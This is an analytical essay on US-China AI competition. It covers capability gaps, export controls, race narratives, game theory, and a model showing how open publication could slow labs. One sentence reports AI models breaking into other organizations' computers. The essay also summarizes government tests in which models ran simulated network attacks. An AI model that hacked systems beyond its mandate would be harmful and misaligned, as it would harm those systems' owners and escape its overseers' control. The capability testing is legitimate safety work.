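# Lowering US-China tension in AI development: whether cooperation between labs or open releases can reduce competitive pressure

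## The competition and the proposals to ease it

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence. People in both countries, more openly in the United States, argue for moving fast because the other country might get ahead. Critics worry that this argument pushes developers to cut corners on safety. They have proposed easing the competition by publishing models and research openly, sharing work on safety, exchanging researchers, holding talks, and even building advanced AI together. Others think the United States should instead stay ahead and guard its advantage.

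### Who competes

Three American companies make the strongest models on public sale: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Their main Chinese rivals are Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). The American side has far more money. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, put Alibaba's planned investment in AI at just over $53 billion across three years. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone.

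Chinese developers are also short of chips. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls, which limit the sale or transfer of technology abroad, to keep the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them out of China. The controls have gaps, some of them deliberate. In July 2025 Washington let the American chipmaker Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China as part of a trade deal in which Beijing loosened its limits on rare earth exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. How far the controls hold China back is disputed.

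The two governments describe their aims differently. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a statement by President Trump that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. Beijing's plan, published a few days later, emphasizes international cooperation, help for developing countries and a governance system run through the United Nations. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). DeepSeek and Alibaba, however, do talk about general intelligence as a goal.

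### How far apart they are

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In early December 2026, the best of them are American, and outsiders can use them only through their developers' services. The best model that anyone can download is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones. It uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that keeps one scale over time. Raschka took a downloadable model's score and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. As of December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo,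 was 177 days behind.

This number grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. It was 64 on November 4, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro for download, and it reached 93 without any change in either model. It also leaves out anything the companies have not released. If Anthropic or OpenAI had a private model at 337 in July, for example, the American lead in capability is longer than three months.

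Most other measurements give a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, found an average lag of four months for open models from January 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier that April. The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The gap is probably smaller on public tests because developers can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, toward questions they have seen.

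Something similar happened when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) noted that a Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version dropped sharply on the new one. Kimi K3.1 Pro now ranks twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. It is still the highest-placed Chinese model of any kind, so Raschka's figure for open models is also a rough figure for China.

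The gap also depends on the skill being tested. Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of front-end coding tests, which shocked American policymakers who had taken comfort in a lead of six to twelve months. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which Kimi K3 trailed the strongest American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the strongest American models got to step 28.5. The models were also tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models managed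 to run code of their own choosing on the target for 20 of the 41 on average, and Kimi K3 never did. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model lagged by six to seven months on Epoch AI's hacking index.

The evidence supports only a rough estimate of the lag. Three or four months is reasonable for broad capability, and roughly six to ten months for hacking or for tests with unpublished questions.

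### Where the pressure comes from

Competitive pressure is the incentive for a developer or government to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival might get ahead. Suppose a company has finished training a model and its safety staff want two more months of testing. The delay would use up most of a three-month lead over the nearest rival but only a sixth of a one-year lead, so the company has more reason to cut testing short when its rival is close behind.

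The most ordinary source of this pressure is commercial reward. The company with the best model can charge for it, and Chan observed that American developers, who mostly keep their models closed, have been far more successful than Chinese ones at earning direct revenue from them. Anthropic would still face this pressure from OpenAI and Google if China had no AI industry.

Governments' fear of military or political disadvantage adds to the competitive pressure. Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defense, and one stated purpose of the US chip controls is to keep American technology from them. But the controls of 2022 and 2023 also alarmed China's government and gave it a reason to hurry. Chan said they "sent shockwaves through China's party-state system" and made self-sufficiency in chips a national priority, and the latest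 five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures" to get around them.

Then there is national prestige, which is harder to measure and easy to underrate. China's 2017 AI plan made the technology a pillar of national strength, and its later diplomacy presents the country as a leader in AI for the good of humanity. Trump's phrase about dominance has as much to do with standing as with security. The press on both sides keeps score. Three months after Axios declared the American lead erased, the state newspaper's China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. (A percentage of a test score says little about time: on Raschka's scale a gap of about 8 percent corresponds to three months.)

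A remedy for one source of competitive pressure may not ease the others. For example, a free model that wipes out a competitor's profits does nothing to reassure a defense ministry, and a hotline between the two governments doesn't help a company that is losing customers. There is also disagreement about how much of the total pressure comes from the other country and how much from rivals at home.

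### What a developer gives away

Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to its developer's computers, so the developer can set the price, watch for misuse and cut people off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training, and then run or modify the model without asking. "Open source" is a stricter term. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserved it for releases that also include the training data and code, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Few prominent releases go that far. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the software organization Mozilla, examined sixteen of them and found none that came with the full data recipe.

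Kimi K3 is a good example of what sits in between. Moonshot first offered it as a service on July 16, 2026, and released the weights eleven days later. They take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* publicly describes the model in considerable technical detail. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers and contains 896 specialized sub-networks, or "experts." It uses 16 of them for each piece of text, so only 104 billion parameters are active at once. Moonshot also published a technical report and some of the software it had built for training and running AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

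Moonshot did not release Kimi K3's training data. NVIDIA's (2026) catalog entry for the model lists the amount of text, the amount of image data, the collection method and the labeling method as "Undisclosed." The technical material does explain how Moonshot collected data, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Outsiders can run the model, study its internals and train it further, but without the data they cannot rebuild it from scratch.

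Moonshot also kept some commercial control over Kimi K3. Under the license, a company that sells access to AI models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially. Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling the model "open weight" and never "open source." In October, Moonshot again offered a paid service before releasing the weights, this time for K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training.

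Open publication means publishing the findings that make models more capable. It goes further than releasing weights because a rival can build those findings into its own next model. Moonshot also did some of this, describing a new design that, by its own estimate, gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of training as its previous generation's design. Z.ai has already adopted a method that DeepSeek invented to process long texts with less computation. American companies, by contrast, share less of their leading research than they used to, which Chan says has happened as the cost of computing has grown. Competitors can still learn something from a closed model by collecting its answers and training their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale.

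### The proposals and their aims

Open release of weights or findings is meant to reduce the commercial reward for having the leading model first, since everybody would soon have it. Sharing safety research would give rivals each other's methods for testing and controlling models, making it less of a burden for each to be careful. Researcher exchanges would let scientists spend time in the other country's laboratories and universities, so each side would have to guess less about the other's work and intentions.

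Talks can be official, between government representatives who can commit their states, or unofficial (often called Track 2), between scientists, scholars and former officials who cannot. Chan, who wants the United States to keep its advantage, nevertheless suggested common safety protocols and a channel for sharing information about suspicious use. One reason was that an attacker can split a job between American and Chinese models so that neither company sees enough of it to be alarmed.

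The most ambitious idea is a joint laboratory where the two countries would build frontier models together. They would no longer be competing with each other, though they could still have other rivals. Some people would prefer a limit on the speed of development that binds every developer. Such a limit would need verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying.

Supporters of a protected American lead also worry about haste, but they think anything that helps China catch up makes the pressure worse. They argue that a leader who is a year ahead can use part of that time for safety work, while a three-month lead is too short to allow it.

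People who argue about these measures often have different aims in mind without noticing. One aim is to reduce hostility, so that the two governments see each other less as threats and are less likely to misread each other's moves. Another is to slow progress at the frontier. A third is to make development safer at any pace, with fewer accidents and less misuse from models of a given capability. Progress on one aim does not guarantee progress on the others, and sometimes sets them back.

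Cheap access to a strong model such as Kimi K3 may well weaken the commercial reason to race, but the model's published design can also speed up development by making everyone's next model better. On safety, the British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, and it completed the whole simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker than it sounds, but Moonshot cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. As for hostility, Washington and Silicon Valley first reacted with alarm.

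The other proposals have milder versions of the same problem. A shared method for making models more reliable makes them safer but also easier to sell, which may bring the next release forward. Two countries that pool their best researchers and chips in one laboratory might trust each other more but also reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Regular talks could calm both governments without slowing any developer. A common rule without good verification could slow the honest side while each side accuses the other of cheating.

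## How much of the pressure comes from the other country

Talks, exchanges and joint projects with China can remove only the part of the competitive pressure that China causes. If American companies hurry mainly because they compete with one another, an agreement with Beijing would leave most of the pressure in place. How much pressure China causes depends both on what Chinese developers and officials are trying to do and on what Americans believe about them, since a government can hurry because it wrongly believes another country is racing it.

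### The dispute over whether there is a race

Almost everyone agrees that the US and China compete over AI. They disagree about whether China is trying to be first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), and whether the country that builds it first will permanently dominate the other.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief about the winner the dominance doctrine and sets out its premises. AI takes over AI research, so that even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses that lead to build weapons and defenses good enough to disarm its rivals easily, and it keeps its AI under control throughout. Coming second by a few months is a catastrophe if all of this holds, but it means losing some sales and prestige if small leads don't compound.

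Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that the narrative of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors," in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). He grants that AI could one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he objects that Americans attribute to China a plan it shows few signs of having.

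Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, lays out much of the evidence. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and ease demographic problems. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Beijing has also made no concerted move to centralize the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would need. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, thinks true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world.

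In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, divides the competition into several contests: the best models, the computing infrastructure, the technology and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. The United States leads in the first two, with roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power against about 10 percent for Chinese companies. China could lead in the others. Kahl expects each country to end up ahead in different parts, with no single point at which either country wins. This should reassure people who fear one decisive defeat, but defense ministries may still worry because China might gain ground in military platforms.

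There is also evidence that some of the pressure comes from China. In 2017, five years before the American chip controls, China's government announced that it meant to be a world leader in AI by 2030. American alarm began as a response to that plan, not as an invention of lobbyists. The five-year plan released in March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." Transformer reads this as noncommittal, and the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI, so the phrase is weak evidence for either view.

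The companies' aims are less ambiguous. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba and Meta among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. In October 2025, NBC News reported that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not appear to be racing, "at any rate in public," but cite that report as evidence against their view.

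The financial evidence depends on which companies one compares. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu (now Z.ai) with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Using Alibaba instead would have weakened the contrast, because its three-year spending plan is about four times Microsoft's figure. But one year of that plan is still under 3 percent of what the four big American companies intended to spend in 2026.

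The published record on the Chinese state's aims supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. A secret program is possible, though a large one would need chips that China is short of. Chinese companies have aims more like those of American companies. Their results also matter more to an American developer than their intentions, because a Chinese rival three months behind puts pressure on that developer whatever the Chinese government wants from AI.

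### How the fear could make itself true

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state then takes precautions of its own, which alarm the first. Both can end up worse off even if neither meant any harm.

Officials in the Biden administration came to think that AGI might arrive soon and give its first owner a lasting advantage, so they tried to keep advanced chips from China. They meant this as a precaution, but Beijing saw it as an attempt to hold China back. It pushed harder to make its own chips and retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having built it despite the controls, the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as proof of a close race. He cited it to defend Trump's decision to revoke a safeguard, Biden's executive order on AI, which he said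 had "hamstrung" American companies.

People who argue for caution also lose influence at home. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the American AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant complained that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for those in China who wanted safety guardrails. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in *Beyond the AI Race* that race talk encourages officials to read even defensive measures as offensive and makes cooperation look like conceding an advantage. In Washington, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules.

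Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so each side has to guess at the other's strength. Xiao adds that a malfunctioning system could look like a deliberate attack. The analyst Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, fears that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to AGI using chips made there. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research, but they are less confident about what would happen if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

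So far the cycle has clearly played out in chips, where American controls strengthened an ambition China already had. The evidence that it has pushed Beijing into a race for superintelligence is much weaker. Washington has also competed inconsistently. After letting Nvidia's H20 back into China, it approved exports of the more powerful H200 in December 2025.

### Three games

Whether talks can stop such a cycle depends on what each side most wants, and game theory can make this precise. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to hold back for safety or to race, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

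| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whatever China does: it gets 4 points instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Talks have to produce a way to catch and punish cheating, because each side gains by breaking a promise made at a summit. With these numbers, a guaranteed penalty of more than one point would make holding back the better choice whatever the other side does.

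| Chicken | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) illustrates the game of chicken with the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive toward a cliff and the first to swerve loses. The worst result comes when neither swerves. Each player wants to do the opposite of the other, so the stable outcomes are the two in which one side races and the other gives way. Talks can settle who gives way on what, and a hotline may prevent a disaster that neither side wants. But talks also let both governments bluff, since a government gets its best result by convincing its rival that it will never slow down.

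| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. If AI development is like this, both countries do best by holding back together, and neither gains by racing while the other holds back. Each would race only for fear that the other will. Talks and visits can then help a lot by making each side more confident that the other will hold back.

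How much confidence they need depends on how much they lose if their trust is misplaced. Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to the United States on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If American officials accept the dominance doctrine and rate being left behind at −7 instead of 1, they face a sharper security dilemma: they would need to be more than 90 percent sure that China will hold back before doing so themselves, even though a joint slowdown is still what they want most.

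Babic and Wong claim that AI is a stag hunt, a term they say some economists use for situations where a good is excludable but not strictly rivalrous. A good is excludable if its owner can shut people out, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. They argue that AI models are excludable because OpenAI was able to block users in China, but not strictly rivalrous because anyone can run a copy of DeepSeek's model without depriving anyone else.

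That doesn't follow, because whether a good is rivalrous or excludable does not settle how the players rank the outcomes, which is what separates the three games. Babic and Wong also argue that countries gain more by cooperating than by working alone, but holding back together beats racing together in all three tables. A stag hunt also requires each side to prefer joint restraint to being the only one that races, and they don't show this. A copy of a model may be non-rivalrous, but the two countries can't both have military superiority over each other.

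The case for cooperation is stronger for accidents, because neither government gains if the other mistakes a software failure for an attack. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, and they note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

Whether the contest over who leads resembles a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on whether officials think they could control what they build. Officials who expect to control a superintelligence and dominate with it would most like to race while the other country holds back, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Those who expect to lose control have little to gain from winning, so their preferences are closer to the stag hunt. The two governments may differ, and if just one has prisoner's dilemma preferences,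 both will probably race. Even fear of losing control may not be enough to prevent a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in a 2025 strategy paper on superintelligence, warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

### Rivalry among American firms

The most immediate threat to a leading American developer is usually another American developer. On Artificial Analysis's index, eleven models rank above the top Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Anthropic were four weeks ahead of OpenAI and thirteen weeks ahead of Moonshot, its lead would still be only four weeks if Moonshot disappeared.

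*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes how visible this rivalry was on September 29, 2026. OpenAI launched a range of products that day, including a personal assistant, to make its AI more persistent and independent. During the presentation, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers. A leaked prospectus showed that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could pass $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." OpenAI said it would delay its own share sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. With this much money at stake, these companies have plenty of reason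 to hurry even without competition from China.

The more successfully American companies cooperate to slow down, the larger China's share of the remaining pressure becomes. In the example, a pact between Anthropic and OpenAI would remove the four-week limit, and Moonshot, thirteen weeks behind, would become the nearest competitor.

They have made a start on cooperating, though not on slowing down. On the same September day, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

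- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that they will help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
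- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and oversees them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may train or release a model. The accord creates no legal requirements, although its text acknowledges that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding." Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of a slowdown, called it only "a start."

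In principle, such an accord could ease competitive pressure without limiting how fast companies develop AI. A company loses less by paying for audits if it knows that its competitors are paying for them too. But Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The auditors' findings go to each company's own board, so a company has no obvious way to learn whether its competitors are carrying out the oversight they agreed to. This is the accord's main weakness, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma have little reason to cooperate unless they can check that the others are cooperating too.

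### "China will win" as an argument against regulation

American companies were warning politicians about China long before Chinese models came within months of theirs. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests before the release of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI mentioned China in every proposal in its submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

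The warnings also attract public money. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. An official later judged the warning a sales pitch. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* likewise describes the arms-race story as a critical asset that wins American AI firms US government support.

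Transformer accepts that some of the people making this argument believe it, even if it is also useful to them. The article isn't neutral either, since the site's main funder is a foundation focused on catastrophic risks. But people use the race to justify conflicting policies. Anthropic says that beating China requires tighter chip controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Biden administration tried to win by restricting chips, while David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to be pushed into making its own. All of them may really fear China, but that fear can't be what determines which policy they choose.

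Competitive pressure does not block every rule either. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight in June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing the ceremony for a similar one.

The warning is better judged by how long a proposed rule would delay American developers. Two extra weeks of testing would use about 15 percent of a 93-day lead, and less if the company kept working on its next model in the meantime. "China will win" is therefore a poor objection to a rule like that, but a serious one to a six-month halt that applies only to American developers, because the halt would last longer than most estimates of the American lead in broad capability. An agreement with Beijing could make the greatest difference in the case of a halt, because the strongest argument against it would be much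 weaker if Chinese developers had to stop as well and Washington could check that they had.

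## The reward for being first, and how open publication could remove it

A halt that binds every developer needs somebody to negotiate it, check compliance and punish cheating. Open publication looks simpler. If all developers published their findings immediately, nobody could get ahead by working faster, which would remove one of the main reasons to hurry.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supports this idea with a mathematical model of competing AI labs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), arguing that openness makes the race tighter, so the leader can no longer risk slowing down. Both arguments are sound on their own assumptions, which are very different.

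### Why a lab refuses to wait

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Several labs go through this period at the same time. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

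In the model, speed is dangerous because safety knowledge takes time to build up, so a lab that reaches a given level of capability sooner knows less about controlling what it has built. If any lab causes a catastrophe by losing control of AI, every lab loses everything. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize on top of the normal value of its business. Arriving early makes a lab more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it, since customers can switch to a later AI model.

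Whether a lab should accept a month's delay depends on five quantities:

- *V*, the value of a month, is how much danger one more month of delay removes. The measure of danger is the cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risks of catastrophe. A *V* of 1 percent a month means that a month's delay lowers this sum by 0.01.
- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving the same profits a month later.
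- *κ* (kappa) is the contest's sensitivity to timing. A head start of *L* months multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^(*κL*), where *e* is about 2.718.
- *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. It has nothing to do with circles.

Suppose *N* equal labs are moving at the same speed, and one considers arriving a month later. Its models account for only 1/*N* of the total danger, so its delay removes *V*/*N*. A small fall in the hazard raises the lab's expected gains by the same percentage, so this benefit can be compared with what the lab loses by waiting.

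One cost is *r*. The other is a smaller chance of the prize. The lab's chance starts at 1/*N*, and a short delay lowers it at a rate of *κ* × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*) per month. As a fraction of the original chance, that is *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*. The prize makes up only a share *π* of what the lab expects to gain, so the loss comes to *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. The lab accepts the delay if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*

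or, after multiplying both sides by *N*,

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

A common rule, which limits the speed of every lab at once, changes the calculation. All the labs arrive a month later together, so nobody's chance of the prize moves. Their delay removes the whole of *V*, and all they give up is *r*. As a group they accept the month if

*V* ≥ *r*

In the baseline there are three labs, *r* is 0.25 percent a month, *κ* is 0.075 and *π* is 0.5. Arriving a month before two level rivals raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33.3 to 35.0 percent, a relative increase of about one twentieth. Half of the lab's expected gain comes from the prize, so arriving early raises the total by about 2.5 percent. Adding 0.25 percent for earlier profits gives 2.75 percent, and multiplying by three gives a hurdle of 8.3 percent a month, compared with 0.25 percent under a common rule. A racing lab therefore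 turns down delays worth up to 33 times what the labs would lose if they all waited together.

The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 8.3 percent. Ordinary impatience adds 0.25, and the remaining 0.5 arises because each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two.

### From 18 months to 69

Each further month of delay reduces the danger by less, because labs have already had more time to learn. Racing labs stop slowing down when another month would still reduce the danger by 8.3 percent, while labs under a common rule continue until it would reduce the danger by only 0.25 percent. The table shows both outcomes and what happens if only one of the two causes of haste disappears.

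| Three labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for speed, but each lab counts a third of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

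(The 37 months comes from putting a research share of 3.1 percent into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

Two assumptions explain why labs could cut research by a factor of more than 800 and take only about four times as long. The labs' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, and quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its speed. A slow lab therefore does much of its research later, with far more chips.

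The two causes of haste also multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs only a third as much private reward to justify a given risk, and the prize is by far the largest reward. The effect of removing the prize therefore depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the labs already count all the danger they create closes only 39 percent.

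These numbers are assumptions, not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative. Gan also assumed the size of the prize and a research share of 50 percent for the racing labs, then chose *κ* so that the labs would pick that share. The model is therefore not evidence that labs will race this fast. It does imply that if they did so when a month's delay was worth 8.3 percent, impatience and disregard for others could not explain it, because together they produce a hurdle of only 0.75 percent.

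Gan also tests a lower risk, a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The racing hurdle drops to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. Slowing down together lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent, a fall of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline. The prize explains 44 percent of the gap, averaged over both orders of removal, down from 65 percent.

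If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and disregard for others would be enough to push labs past the 50 percent research share, even without the prize. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, though these were not based on the assumption of a full-speed takeoff. People who think the risk is that low have much less reason to believe removing the prize would slow anyone down.

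### More labs, one careful lab, and the White House accord

Each lab hurries more as labs are added, because it has more rivals to win the prize from and its share of the total danger shrinks. With the same prize, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four labs, that chance rises to 81 percent, as they put in everything except the fixed 5 percent for safety and finish in under 15 months.

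This comparison assumes that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, the hurdle for each lab can fall as others join, but the total risk still rises from one lab to five in the cases Gan computed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which firms shift resources from safety toward speed as a fixed pool is divided among more of them. In a large enough market, the firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

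One careful lab can't do much about this by itself. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to the 0.06 percent that the common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. A voluntary promise by all three to follow the rule wouldn't hold either. At that slow pace, another month of delay is worth 0.25 percent to the group, far below the 8.3 percent that a single lab demands, so each would gain by breaking the promise.

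Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not slow the labs down, because it sets no limit on speed and so leaves the racing hurdle at 8.3 percent. Writing the accord's four layers of control into law would make them binding but still leave speed to the companies. The accord's audits could lower the risk by raising safety effort, although the labs would offset part of that gain by racing faster.

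### Why immediate publication would slow everyone

A common rule needs an enforcer, and competitors who agree on a rule may run into antitrust law. Open publication could have the same effect on speed as a common rule. Gan considers an ideal form, in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. All labs would then work from the same knowledge, so a discovery by any of them would advance them all equally.

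Open publication removes the contest, because a lab cannot use findings to get ahead if its rivals receive them at the same time. If Anthropic doubled its research, OpenAI and Google would advance just as much, so each lab would still have a one-in-three chance of winning the reward for being first.

It also makes each lab count all the danger its research adds. When labs work separately, a lab can bring its own arrival forward by a month while adding only its own third of the extra danger. With shared findings, it can't arrive a month earlier unless everyone does. Bringing the date forward by a month now costs the full *V* and gains only *r*. This is the same comparison that the labs would make under a common rule:

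*V* ≥ *r*

In the baseline, the average research share falls to 0.06 percent, the takeoff period lengthens to 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent. Each lab slows down out of self-interest, because more research would endanger it without giving it any advantage.

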